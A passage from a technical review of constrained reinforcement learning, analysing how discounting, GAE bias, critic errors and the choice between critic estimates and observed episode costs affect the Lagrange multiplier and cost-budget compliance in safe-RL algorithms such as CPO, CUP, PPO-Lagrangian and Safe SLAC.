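| 0.9999 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

At γ = 0.9999 the conversion hardly matters, but Zhang and Ross (2021) report in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that leading algorithms typically break down when the discount factor is too close to one.

One reason is that the critic learns slowly. If every prediction is too low by the same amount and each round of updates replaces all predictions with their targets, the error is multiplied by γ each round. Halving it takes 69 rounds at γ = 0.99, 693 at 0.999 and about 6,900 at 0.9999. Meanwhile, the policy changes, and the critic's predictions lag further behind the current policy's costs.

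Raising γ also weakens theoretical guarantees. The bound on violations in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the main term by about 100 if nothing else changes, while the converted budget grows only about sixfold. Similarly, Zhang and Ross prove that two standard bounds on how much a policy step improves the reward become infinitely loose as γ approaches one, even after rescaling to reward per step.

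### Undiscounted critics with a clock

A critic can drop the discount altogether if it knows the time. Its target is

y = c + Q_c(s′, a′, t + 1)

with a future cost of zero after the last step. The prediction at the start is then the expected episode cost, whatever the timing, and needs no conversion. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) analyses a setting of this kind, with a separate value function for each step and a budget on the expected cost over the whole horizon.

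The dual update must then use only starting states. If a policy's cost of 25 is spread evenly over an episode, its remaining cost averaged over all steps is about 12.5, so using that average would make λ stop changing at a true episode cost of 50 rather than 25. But starting states are scarce in a replay buffer. A batch of 256 transitions contains a starting state only about a quarter of the time, so it is better to store them separately.

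The critic also has more to learn. A batch of 20 episodes contains only 20 examples of any given time step, so the critic has to generalise from neighbouring steps. Errors accumulate over the whole episode, so an average shortfall of 0.01 per step lowers the starting prediction by 10. That is 40% of the budget, the same proportion as at γ = 0.99.

The greater drawback of an undiscounted critic is noise in the policy step. At the crossing, the two routes differ by 1.99 in predicted cost. If later costs are independent from step to step, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.1 with γ = 0.99, but 4.9 without discounting over a full episode. Without discounting, it would therefore take about 20 times as many samples to tell the two routes apart equally well from observed sums. Bootstrapping reduces this noise but makes the estimates depend on the critic's own errors.

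### Limiting the average cost per step

Another option is to replace the episode budget with a limit on the long-run average cost per step, here 25/1,000 = 0.025. The dual update can use the average of observed costs, as in the algorithm of Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, and no discount enters it. The critic then predicts how far future costs will exceed or fall short of that average:

(c₀ − c̄) + (c₁ − c̄) + (c₂ − c̄) + …

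where c̄ is the policy's average cost. Zhang and Ross define the equivalent quantity for rewards. Their average-reward version of TRPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, clearly outperformed the discounted original on the hardest simulated robots they tested. The experiments had no cost constraint, so they show that learning without a discount is practical but not that it keeps an agent within a budget.

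For episodes of fixed length, the average cost per step reflects the episode budget only if the calculation includes the resets. Suppose all 25 costs occur in the first 100 steps. Over repeated episodes, the average is 0.025, the correct value. If the calculation instead treats each episode as continuing forever, the early costs contribute nothing to the average and the policy appears perfectly safe. Early termination can make the average too high. An episode that ends after 100 steps with 5 costs has an average of 0.05, twice the limit, although it uses only a fifth of the episode budget.

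Stability depends on how quickly the agent can move between parts of the environment. Zhang and Ross assume that the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state. Their bound on the effect of a policy change grows with Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps needed to reach a state drawn at random from those the policy visits in the long run. If the robot can get stuck in one corner for thousands of steps, this constant is large, and a small change in the policy can greatly change its average cost.

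The dual update and the policy step can use different discounting. An undiscounted cost sets λ at the right level, while a discounted critic gives the policy step a less noisy comparison between actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels* uses this combination, updating λ from undiscounted episode costs. The dual update then counts early and late costs equally, but the policy still can't learn to avoid an action whose costs are so far ahead that the critic discounts them to almost nothing.

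## Bias in cost advantages from generalized advantage estimation

On-policy algorithms such as PPO usually estimate cost advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the critic's predictions with the costs observed after each action. GAE still pushes the policy in the right direction if the critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere, but if the critic's error depends on where an action leads, GAE passes part of it on to the policy. CPO and related algorithms also use cost advantages to predict whether the next policy will meet the budget, and even a uniform error can affect that prediction.

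### Mixing predictions with observed costs

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed the method for rewards. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, apply the same formula to costs. It starts from the critic's one-step prediction error:

δ_t = c_t + γV_c(s_{t+1}) − V_c(s_t)

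At the crossing in the running example, V_c is 1.985, the average of 2.98 and 0.99. Going straight incurs a cost of 1 and leads to a state with a predicted cost of 2.00, so δ_t = 1 + 1.98 − 1.985 = 0.995, which is the cost advantage of going straight. When the next state is partly random, a single δ_t is noisy, but its average equals the cost advantage if the critic is accurate.

GAE adds the later prediction errors with decaying weights:

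Â_t = δ_t + γλ_GAE δ_{t+1} + (γλ_GAE)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ_GAE lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the multiplier λ. At λ_GAE = 0, the estimate is δ_t alone, so the critic estimates all costs after the first step. At λ_GAE = 1, the predictions for all later states cancel, which leaves the discounted sum of observed costs minus V_c(s_t).

### How the critic's error enters the advantage

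Let e(s) be the critic's predicted cost in state s minus the true value. This error changes δ_t by γe(s_{t+1}) − e(s_t). The error at the next state therefore enters the sum twice, with weight γ from δ_t and −γλ_GAE from δ_{t+1}, which leaves γ(1 − λ_GAE). The same happens at every later state, so the total error in the estimated advantage is

−e(s_t) + γ(1 − λ_GAE) Σ (γλ_GAE)ˡ e(s_{t+l+1})

where the sum runs over l = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

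The term −e(s_t) is the same for every action in s_t. The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the gradient of that action's log-probability, and these gradients average to zero under the policy because probabilities sum to one. The term therefore changes the noise in the policy gradient but not its average. This holds only approximately in PPO, which limits how far one update can change an action's probability and applies the limit differently to positive and negative advantages.

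The sum depends on the action because the action affects which states come next. Suppose the critic is accurate at the crossing and along the detour but predicts 1 too little in every state after going straight. With γ = 0.99 and λ_GAE = 0.95, the estimated advantage of going straight is 0.83 too low. The cost difference between the routes then appears to be 1.16 instead of 1.99, so going straight seems to gain 2.07 reward per unit of cost instead of 1.21. At λ = 1.525, the detour is the better choice, but the policy step favours going straight.

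How much of the critic's error carries into the advantage estimate depends on how many steps the error lasts. The middle columns of the table show the error in the advantage when the critic is off by 1 in the next state only, or in all later states. The last column shows the standard deviation of a single estimate, which rises with λ_GAE, when the critic is accurate and each step independently has a 2.5% chance of a cost.

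| λ_GAE | Critic off by 1 in the next state only | Critic off by 1 in all later states | Standard deviation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |

At λ_GAE = 0.95, GAE nearly removes an isolated error but keeps most of a persistent one. This is a problem for costs because a critic that has missed a hazard tends to underestimate cost along the whole approach to it. Setting λ_GAE to 1 removes the bias if the observed costs run to the end of the episode, but the variance is then almost six times as high as at 0.95, so the same precision takes about six times as many samples.

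### A collision 50 steps ahead

Discounting reduces the weight of distant costs, while λ_GAE shifts part of the remaining weight from observed costs to the critic's predictions. With γ = 0.99, a collision 50 steps ahead has a discounted weight of 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605. The shortfall from 1 is part of the discount mismatch and remains even with a perfect critic. In GAE with λ_GAE = 0.95, the observed collision enters directly with a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)⁵⁰ = 0.047. The other 0.558, about 92% of the discounted weight, has to come from the critic's predictions in the states along the way. These predictions supply all of it if they are accurate and none of it if they don't reflect the coming collision.

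Schulman and colleagues draw the same distinction for rewards, where γ below 1 introduces bias however accurate the critic is, but λ_GAE below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. They suggest this is why the best λ_GAE in their experiments was much lower than the best γ.

A critic that fails to predict distant costs can make GAE rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose one route always leads to a collision 50 steps later, while another has a 10% chance of an immediate collision and is safe after that. Their true discounted costs are 0.605 and 0.1. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, GAE gives them average costs of 0.047 and 0.1, so the more dangerous route looks safer. In this example, λ_GAE must exceed about 0.965 to restore the correct order.

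An on-policy critic shouldn't keep errors that large for long. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues trains the critic on Â_t + V_c(s_t), which mixes observed costs and predictions in the same proportions as GAE. If each round of training replaced every prediction with its average target, a uniform error would shrink to 83% of its size per round and would halve in about four rounds, compared with 69 for one-step targets. Schulman and colleagues instead trained their reward critic on complete discounted sums of rewards, and noticed no difference in performance when they tried mixed targets. Errors that more training doesn't fix, such as those from hazards too small for the network to represent, are the most likely to remain in the cost advantages.

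The order of the updates also affects the advantages. Schulman and colleagues calculate advantages before refitting the critic to the new batch. If the critic were refitted first and overfitted until every δ_t was zero, every advantage would be zero too. In a Lagrangian method, a cost critic that was refitted first and memorised the few costly steps in a batch would remove the cost signal from the policy step, and raising λ could not restore it because λ would be multiplying zero.

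### The indirect route to λ in PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an adaptive multiplier, λ. Its policy step uses A_r − λA_c. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes a standard implementation that estimates both advantages with GAE. *SoNIC* (2024), which uses PPO-Lagrangian to steer robots through crowds, explains that the budget doesn't appear in this expression because it adds the same constant whatever the robot does, so its advantage is zero. The algorithm updates λ from the average observed cost.

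Errors in the cost advantage can therefore affect λ only by changing the policy and thus the costs it incurs. If GAE passes on a uniform scale error, the dual update compensates for it, as described earlier. A critic that misses hazards distorts the cost advantage less evenly, because GAE gives distant costs much less weight than near ones.

Suppose the correct multiplier is 1.21 and the critic predicts zero everywhere. An immediate collision still carries the full penalty of 1.21, but a collision 50 steps ahead carries 0.06 instead of 0.73. To penalise the distant collision correctly, λ would have to be about 15.7, 13 times as high, and the agent would then give up far too much reward to avoid immediate collisions. If the agent can meet the budget by avoiding near hazards, λ will rise until it does. The true cost ends up at 25, but the agent earns less reward than it could because it avoids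 the wrong hazards. If distant collisions alone exceed the budget, λ keeps rising until their small weight is enough to change the policy, or until λ reaches a cap.

### Predicting the next policy's cost

CPO uses cost advantages more directly. Before each update it has data only from the current policy π_k, so it estimates the cost of a candidate policy π as

J_c(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[A_c(s, a)]

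and requires the result to stay within the limit. The average is over states that π_k visits and actions that π would take there. All costs here are discounted, so the limit in the running example is the converted budget of 2.5. The factor 1/(1 − γ) = 100 turns an average difference per step into a difference in total discounted cost. If the candidate's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.005, for example, the formula predicts that the cost will rise by 0.5.

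The same factor magnifies errors, so if every estimated advantage is 0.01 too low, the predicted cost is 1 too low, which is 40% of the limit. A uniform critic error of e changes the average GAE estimate by −e(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ_GAE) and the predicted cost by −e/(1 − γλ_GAE). At λ_GAE = 0.95, a critic that is 0.06 too high everywhere makes the predicted cost about 1 too low.

The bias here has the opposite sign from the bias that arises when the critic's average prediction drives the multiplier. GAE subtracts the critic's prediction for the current state, so a critic that underestimates cost makes the next policy's estimated cost too high, which leads to caution. To explain violations through GAE, the underestimation that Gao and colleagues measured in CPO would have to be larger after some actions than after others.

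In practice, CPO approximates the constraint linearly around the current policy, as Yang and colleagues describe. The approximation starts from the measured J_c(π_k), and its slope comes from the gradient of the cost advantages. An error that is the same for every advantage doesn't change the slope, but an error in their scale does.

Suppose the estimated cost advantages are κ times the true ones, the policy always uses all the cost it is allowed, and the limit on step size never binds. To correct an excess of x, CPO makes a predicted change of −x, which is really a change of −x/κ. Leaving discounting aside, a policy with a cost of 30 and a limit of 25 then develops as follows:

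| κ | Cost after one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 23.8 | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 25.6 |

Understated cost advantages make CPO overcorrect, and below κ = 0.5 the swings in cost would grow until the step-size limit contained them. Overstated advantages make CPO approach the cost limit slowly, which prolongs any initial violation. Neither error changes where the cost settles, as a biased dual signal would, because each update starts from the observed cost of the current policy.

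Yang and colleagues' CUP algorithm first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the constraint. In theory, its multiplier update includes a GAE term for the predicted change in cost. They drop this term, arguing that it is close to zero because the new policy stays close to the old one. The practical algorithm therefore updates the multiplier using only the difference between the episodes' observed discounted cost and the limit. This removes the critic from the multiplier update, although cost advantages still shape the policy in the second step.

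### Centring and rescaling

Centring subtracts the batch's average estimated cost advantage from every estimate. With an accurate critic, advantages average to zero under the current policy, so centring removes only sampling noise. With an inaccurate critic, it also removes the whole level error from CPO's prediction, even if that error differs between states. This works because the candidate's action probabilities sum to one in each state, so a level error there contributes the same amount whatever the candidate policy is. The batch average measures the sum of these contributions.

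Kanwar and colleagues get the same protection in SB-TRPO without centring. Before accepting a policy step, their algorithm checks that the new policy's estimated cost is no higher than the old policy's. Both estimates use the same batch, so a level error cancels except for sampling noise.

Rescaling, which divides the advantages by their standard deviation, has a bigger effect. At the crossing, the reward advantages are ±1.2 and the cost advantages are ±0.995. Dividing each set by its own standard deviation turns both into ±1, so the preferred route changes at λ = 1 instead of 1.21. A uniform scale error, such as the critic halving all cost differences, disappears because it doesn't change the rescaled values.

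However, normalization also removes the real scale of the costs. If the agent becomes safer and the standard deviation of its cost advantages falls from 1 to 0.1, each unit of cost counts ten times as much at the same λ. In PPO-Lagrangian, the dual update can compensate by lowering λ, but this takes time, and the agent may be too cautious until then. In CPO, a rescaled advantage no longer predicts the change in actual cost. For example, dividing by a standard deviation of 2 has the same effect as κ = 0.5 and produces the swings in the table.

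Combining the reward and cost advantages before rescaling them is safer. *SoNIC* divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ to stabilise training, which keeps policy steps from growing with λ and leaves the balance between reward and cost unchanged. None of these operations corrects an error that depends on which state the action leads to.

### CUP's bounds

Yang and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on how much a policy change can alter reward and cost when the advantages come from GAE. For costs, the upper limit is

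J_c(π) − J_c(π_k) ≤ (1/(1 − γ̃)) E[Â + B·D]

Here γ̃ = γ(1 − λ_GAE)/(1 − γλ_GAE), Â is the GAE cost advantage, and D measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ in a state. The factor B can be simplified to

B = 2γ̃ε(γλ_GAE(|S| − 1) + 1)/(1 − γ)

where |S| is the number of states and ε is the largest average size of a one-step prediction error under the new policy. The average is over a distribution of states that also depends on λ_GAE.

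At λ_GAE = 0, this bound reduces to CPO's. An earlier version of the paper, *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), claimed a bound tighter than CPO's by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, but the later version only matches CPO's. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the total weight on D is 19,800 at λ_GAE = 0. At λ_GAE = 0.95, the weight is lower than this only if there are at most 21 states, and with 1,000 states it is about 931,000. If positions and speeds are continuous, as in robot control, the bound is infinite, so it doesn't explain why GAE works well on such tasks.

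The cost bound also assumes an exact cost critic. The theorem behind it allows any function of the state in the critic's place and multiplies each prediction error by the ratio of the new to the old action probability, minus 1. Subtracting 1 removes the part of the error already present under the current policy, much as centring does. That part is zero when the critic is exact, so the final formula omits the subtraction, but an algorithm with a learned critic still needs it.

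Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* to limit the probability of a high total cost. They point out that their violation bounds, like CPO's, leave out errors in the estimated advantages and cost returns. Even without those errors, the bounds are loose. The bound on expected cost allows it to exceed its limit by √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, where δ limits the size of the policy step. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and a largest average advantage of 0.01, the permitted excess is 14, compared with a discounted limit of 2.5.

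### Experiments with λ_GAE

There is little direct evidence on how λ_GAE affects cost constraints. Schulman and colleagues experimented only with reward. The best values were between 0.92 and 0.98 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a walking two-legged robot. For a robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. They found that λ_GAE = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. In the robot tasks, the reward arrived on every step, so the critic had plenty to learn from. A critic of rare costs is likely to be less accurate, which favours a higher λ_GAE, but sums of rare costs are also noisy, so these results don't show which value is best for costs.

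As described earlier, Kanwar and colleagues added critics to SB-TRPO and replaced complete observed sums with GAE estimates, which raised reward but made the agent less safe. Each SB-TRPO step must achieve a set fraction of the largest cost reduction available. When they raised this fraction from 0.75 to 0.8 for the GAE version only, the two versions reached similar levels of safety and reward. The cost critic evidently still allowed a good trade-off, which weakens the case that sparse feedback had severely impaired it.

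A uniform scale error can't explain the original difference, because multiplying all cost advantages by the same number leaves SB-TRPO's step unchanged. The cause could be an error in the direction of the cost gradient, a change in noise, or the reward estimates, which also switched to GAE. SB-TRPO has no multiplier, so the experiment doesn't show how λ would have responded.

CUP's average cost was below the limit on all five simulated-robot tasks for which Yang and colleagues tabulate results. They don't credit this to GAE alone, and the baseline FOCOPS, which also uses GAE, exceeded the limit on three of the tasks. Its largest excess was a cost of 102 against a limit of 83. Their sensitivity tests varied the cost limit and other settings but not λ_GAE. Varying λ_GAE in CUP would change the weight on cost as well as the bias, because the algorithm multiplies its cost term by (1 − γλ_GAE)/(1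 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this factor is 5.95 at λ_GAE = 0.95 and 1 at λ_GAE = 1, so the same multiplier would penalise cost about six times less at λ_GAE = 1 unless the experimenters corrected for it.

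## Updating the multiplier from critic estimates or from observed episode costs

Updating λ from observed episode costs keeps the critic's errors out of the dual update, but these costs are noisier than critic predictions and arrive later. Using them also does not correct a policy step that relies on a poor critic. Critic predictions are available at every update, even if no episode has finished, but if they are too high or too low on average, λ settles at a different true cost.

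### The two updates side by side

The critic-driven update averages the critic's predictions over states from the replay buffer:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average Q_c(s, π(s)) − d_γ))

where d_γ is the budget converted to the critic's discounted scale. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* describes this as the update in WCSAC (2021), the extension of SAC that constrains the worst outcomes. The other update averages the undiscounted costs C₁, …, C_n of recent complete episodes:

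λ ← max(0, λ + η((C₁ + … + C_n)/n − d))

The budget needs no conversion here.

Implementations differ in which episodes they average. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of robot hands to pass or throw an object to each other. It runs 512 simulations in parallel, averages the cost of all episodes that end during a round of data collection, and keeps λ between 0 and 5. Simsir and colleagues average over the last ten rounds in which at least one episode ended, and weight each round equally. If one round contains a single episode with a cost of 100 and another contains nine episodes with a cost of 10 each, these two rounds give an estimate of 55, although the average episode cost is 19.

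| | Critic predictions over replay states | Costs of recent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Any error in the critic's level, plus errors from discounting and from the mix of states | None for the policies that ran the episodes |
| Noise | Small within a batch | Large if episodes are few or their costs vary widely |
| Delay | The time the critic takes to learn | The length of an episode and of the averaging window |
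| Old policies | Supply most of the states | Supply only the episodes in the window |
| Requirements | An accurate critic and a converted budget | Complete episodes from the current policy |

The critic's average can have low noise and still be biased. If predictions vary between states with a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch of 256 has a standard error of only 0.06, but a larger batch doesn't reduce an error that all the predictions share.

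Episode costs in the running example have a standard deviation of 4.9 if each step is independent, so the average of ten episodes has a standard error of about 1.5, or 6% of the budget. The longer window also adds delay. With one robot, the costs in a ten-episode window are on average 5,000 steps old. At one round of training for every four steps, as in the SAC-Lagrangian baseline of Simsir and colleagues, the policy goes through about 1,250 rounds in that time.

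Waiting for episodes to end also limits how often λ can change. Simsir and colleagues found the step size harder to transfer between tasks than any other setting, with values from 0.002 to 0.12. They needed a large value, 0.1, for a swimming robot, and attribute this to λ getting few updates because the robot's episodes never end early. This can't be the whole explanation, since episodes of the running robot HalfCheetah also last the full 1,000 steps, yet 0.01 was enough there.

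They also prove a bound that comes from adding up the updates, like the earlier formula for the average estimated cost. If λ starts at zero and never reaches its cap λ_max, the average cost signal over N updates is at most

d + dλ_max/(ηN)

where η multiplies the excess as a fraction of the budget. With d = 25, a cap of 10 and N = 1,000, the bound is 27.5 for η = 0.1 but 50 for η = 0.01, so a slow multiplier permits a long period of violations.

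### Whose behaviour an episode cost measures

An observed cost is correct for the behaviour that produced it, but that may differ from the current policy's behaviour. In the running example, an off-policy algorithm that trains after every step changes its policy 1,000 times during an episode, so a sequence of policies produces the episode's cost. This hardly matters if those policies are similar.

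Training and evaluation costs can also differ because SAC adds randomness to its actions during training, while evaluations often use the policy's average action. If the randomness makes the robot clip hazards, λ settles at a value that keeps the cost within the budget with noise, and the cost without noise ends up below the budget. Removing the noise can also raise the cost, for instance if noise helps the robot out of a hazard where it would otherwise get stuck.

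The gap can be larger when two policies share control. In *RBGA*, a policy trained earlier on recorded data can choose some of the actions during the first 40,000 of 100,000 training iterations, so the episode costs that update λ reflect both policies. If the episode cost is 20 with this guidance but would be 40 without it, λ falls under the budget of 30 that Yu and colleagues use, even though the new policy alone would be well over budget. λ starts to correct this only when the older policy's guidance is withdrawn.

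### Why Safe SLAC switched to episode costs

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels* (2022) contains the best-known report of switching from one signal to the other. Its algorithm, Safe SLAC, controls a robot from small camera images alone. A learned model compresses the images and past actions into an estimate of the robot's state, which the reward and cost critics take as input.

The researchers tried the techniques that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed for TD3, but the critic's bias still kept the agent from learning safe policies. They blame the camera's partial view of the surroundings, the algorithm's use of old data, and the critic's one-step targets, which rely heavily on its own predictions. In the final version, they update λ from the actual undiscounted cost of each training episode, while the discounted critic still guides the policy step.

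The paper gives no results for the discarded version, so readers can't tell how large the bias was or whether the critic overestimated or underestimated cost. It also doesn't specify which of TD3's techniques the researchers tried. If they kept TD3's minimum rule and took the smaller of two cost predictions, they would have made an underestimate worse.

The switch also replaced discounted costs with undiscounted ones and replay states with current episodes. The discount alone could have caused the failure. The cost critic uses γ = 0.995, and the robot makes 500 decisions per episode because it repeats each action once. For a policy with a cost of 25 spread evenly over the episode, a perfect critic predicts only 9.2 at the start. If the discarded version compared this prediction with an undiscounted budget of 25, λ would have stopped changing at a true cost of about 68. The report is therefore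 good evidence that the critic-driven update can fail in practice, but weak evidence about which error was responsible.

When λ was updated from observed episode costs, Safe SLAC learned safe policies on nearly all of six navigation tasks, with three runs per task. The exception was a four-legged robot, whose average cost ended slightly above the limit. Tripling λ's learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.000006 made this robot much safer but reduced its reward. The researchers conclude that their procedure is sensitive to this rate.

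This sensitivity suggests that λ was still rising when training ended, because the step size doesn't affect where λ settles. How fast λ moved is unclear. The text gives a default step size of 0.000002, but the table of settings lists 0.0002. With one update per episode, a constant excess of 15 would raise λ over 1,000 episodes by 0.03 at the smaller step size and by 3 at the larger one. The pseudocode also places the update inside the loop over individual steps, which would make λ move hundreds of times faster.

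### Rare but expensive episodes

Suppose 5% of episodes cost 600 and the rest cost nothing. The mean cost is 30, which is over the budget of 25. Yet a window of ten episodes has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of containing no costly episodes, which would make the unsafe policy look perfectly safe.

The estimate is still right on average, because the other windows overstate the cost. With η = 0.035, a window without costs lowers λ by 0.875, and a window with one costly episode averages 60 and raises λ by 1.225. If λ changes after every episode, a single costly episode stays in the window for ten updates and raises λ by about 12 in total, ten times the value needed at the crossing. Fourteen cost-free updates then return λ to its earlier value. The policy alternates between extreme caution and ignoring costs, and whenever λ reaches zero, clipping introduces a bias.

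A longer window doesn't solve the problem, because one episode's cost has a standard deviation of 131 in this example. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 2.5, half the excess over the budget, takes about 2,700 episodes, or 2.7 million steps. If costs instead occurred independently on one step in forty, four episodes would be enough.

Real agents' costs can be almost this uneven. Tetteh and Fleming ran each of their trained policies for 100 test episodes with a budget of 25. The table shows the results for SAC-Lagrangian on three navigation tasks, averaged over three training runs. The last column is calculated from the other two.

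| Task | Mean cost | Mean of the worst 10% of episodes | Mean of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 2 | 55 | 475 | 8 |
| Car Button 1 | 49 | 331 | 18 |
| Point Push 1 | 8 | 76 | 0.4 |

On Point Goal 2, the mean episode cost is more than twice the budget, but the 90% of episodes with the lowest costs average only 8. A window of ten episodes has about a 35% chance of including none of the 10% with the highest costs, and an update from such a window usually lowers λ.

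A critic can in principle do better because it learns from the whole buffer. A buffer of a million steps holds about 50 of the episodes that cost 600, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 14%. But many of these episodes come from older policies, and rare costs are among the hardest for a critic to learn. Neither signal is reliable here. The window's errors cancel over time if λ stays above zero, but a critic that has not learned the high-cost episodes can stay wrong throughout training.

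### Updates that arrive before any episode ends

Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, which makes training much faster but leaves few policy updates with new episode costs. In Lim and Yoo's default set-up, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and 2,000 robots take 10 steps each between updates. If all robots start together, episodes end in only one of every 100 updates, so a full run of 500 updates yields new episode costs only five times.

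Lim and Yoo first tried reusing costs from the latest completed episodes until new ones arrived. With CPO and the usual budget of 25, the average cost late in training was 55 for a simple point robot and 66 for a car. A Lagrangian method would face a similar problem. If it reused an excess of 15 for 100 updates with η = 0.035, λ would rise by 52.5 before the next measurement.

Even a newly completed episode would be misleading, since it spans 100 versions of the policy. Its early costs come from actions that older versions chose, and those actions also determined where the robot was when the current version started running.

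Their solution is the staggered arrangement described earlier, in which 2,000 robots form 100 groups of 20, and each group covers a different 10-step stretch of the episode. The sampled-cost estimator adds up the average cost per robot from each of the 100 groups. If every group averages 0.25, the estimate is 25. All the costs come from the current policy, although no robot has completed an episode under it. The alternative is the critic's average prediction over the same states.

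With the sampled-cost estimator, staggering the robots reduced the average cost to 27 for the point robot and 29 for the car. Some of the improvement may have come from the policy step, because each batch now covers the whole episode instead of one narrow stretch.

To remove the remaining excess, Lim and Yoo add two margins to the estimate before comparing it with the budget. The first covers sampling noise. For E robots it is

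√(2S² ln(2/δ)/E) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(E − 1))

where S is the standard deviation between robots of the quantity being averaged, R is the range of that quantity, and δ = 0.05 is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. For sampled costs, the quantity is 100 times the robot's cost over its 10 steps, so R is 1,000. If each step has an independent 2.5% chance of a cost, S is 49, and the margin is 7.3 with 2,000 robots and 2.6 with 8,000. Costs that come in clusters make S, and therefore the margin, larger.

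The second margin accounts for the influence of older policies on where the robots are. A neural network estimates how likely the current policy is to reach each starting state, relative to how often that state appears in the batch. For example, if the policy has learned to avoid a dangerous corner but older policies left some robots there, those states should get less weight. The margin is the difference between the reweighted and original costs plus an allowance for noise, if the sum is positive.

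With both margins, the results over eight runs were:

| Robots | Cost with sampled costs | Return with sampled costs | Cost with the critic | Return with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 2,000 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Point, 4,000 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 24.6 | 17.4 |
| Point, 8,000 | 21.2 | 18.8 | 26.9 | 20.6 |
| Car, 2,000 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| Car, 4,000 | 18.4 | 24.4 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
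| Car, 8,000 | 21.1 | 29.6 | 26.4 | 31.2 |

Updating the multiplier from sampled costs kept the average cost below the budget of 25 in all six cases, but the agent earned much less reward when there were few robots. Updating it from the critic's estimates led to higher returns but exceeded the budget in three of the six cases. The first margin measures only how much the estimate varies between robots, so it does not increase when the critic makes the same error for every robot. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that their rule does not account for critic errors.

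Nearly all of the effect came from the first margin. For the point robot with sampled costs, the first margin alone lowered the average cost from 27.1 to 17.4 with 2,000 robots and from 27.0 to 22.7 with 8,000. The correction for older policies had almost no effect on its own, perhaps because the robots end up in much the same places when the policy changes little between updates.

Runs without a margin on the point robot's task help separate noise from bias. As the number of robots grew from 2,000 to 32,000, the average cost fell from 27.1 to 25.1 with sampled costs and from 29.6 to 26.8 with the critic. With sampled costs, nearly all of the excess over the limit of 25 disappeared as noise decreased. An excess of 1.8 remained with the critic, which is consistent with a bias that adding robots doesn't remove.

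These figures all come from CPO, which has no persistent multiplier. Lim and Yoo also trained TRPO-Lagrangian in the same way but report those results only as learning curves, so the size of the effect on λ is less certain. But both methods compare the same kind of estimate with the budget, so a biased estimate should shift their final costs in the same direction.

### Training without new episodes

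An agent that learns offline has no episodes from its current policy. Its dataset contains episode costs, but these come from the policies that collected the data. If the recorded episodes average 40, each dual update adds 0.035 × (40 − 25) = 0.525 to λ, and if they average 10, λ falls to zero and stays there, regardless of how safe the new policy is. Staggering doesn't help, because it needs fresh steps from the current policy.

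Offline training does not run the new policy, so the multiplier update must use an estimate of that policy's cost, usually a critic's prediction. If the critic underestimates the cost, no new experience can correct it, and no observed cost can reveal that the multiplier is wrong until someone deploys the policy.

Some methods continue training online after the offline phase, and Yu and colleagues note that a mismatch between the offline and online multipliers can hamper this step. Suppose an underestimating critic has brought λ to zero offline, but the policy actually costs 60 per episode. With η = 0.035, a single update from observed costs raises λ by 1.225, enough to change the decision at the crossing. The correction is much slower with a small step size, as in *RBGA*, which uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam rescales its steps, so λ rises by about 0.001 per update whatever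 the size of the excess, and would need around 1,200 updates to rise by the same amount.

*RBGA* avoids inheriting a bad multiplier by training a separate online policy, with new critics and an initial λ of 0.001. The offline policy only suggests actions. But a λ near zero is also a poor starting point if the new policy is unsafe, so the offline policy's guidance matters more early in training.

### A correct signal with a poor critic

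Most methods that use episode costs to update λ still use a critic in the policy step. This mixed design compensates for a critic that misjudges all costs by the same factor, but it can fail if the critic can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones. When observed costs are over budget, λ rises, and the policy step gives more weight to the critic's predictions, which are mostly noise. The agent gives up reward to follow them but gains little safety, so costs stay over budget and λ rises further.

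Suppose an episode has 30 crossings. The shortcut has a cost of 4 at 15 of them and no cost at the other 15, so a robot that always takes the shortcut has a total cost of 60. With an accurate critic, it can bring its cost down to 25 by taking the detour at about nine of the dangerous crossings. Now suppose the critic's predictions are random, so that the detour looks safer at half of the crossings of each kind. Once λ is high enough for cost to outweigh reward, the robot takes 15 detours, which is more than it needed, but only half of them are at dangerous crossings. Its cost is still about 30, and raising λ further does not reduce it.

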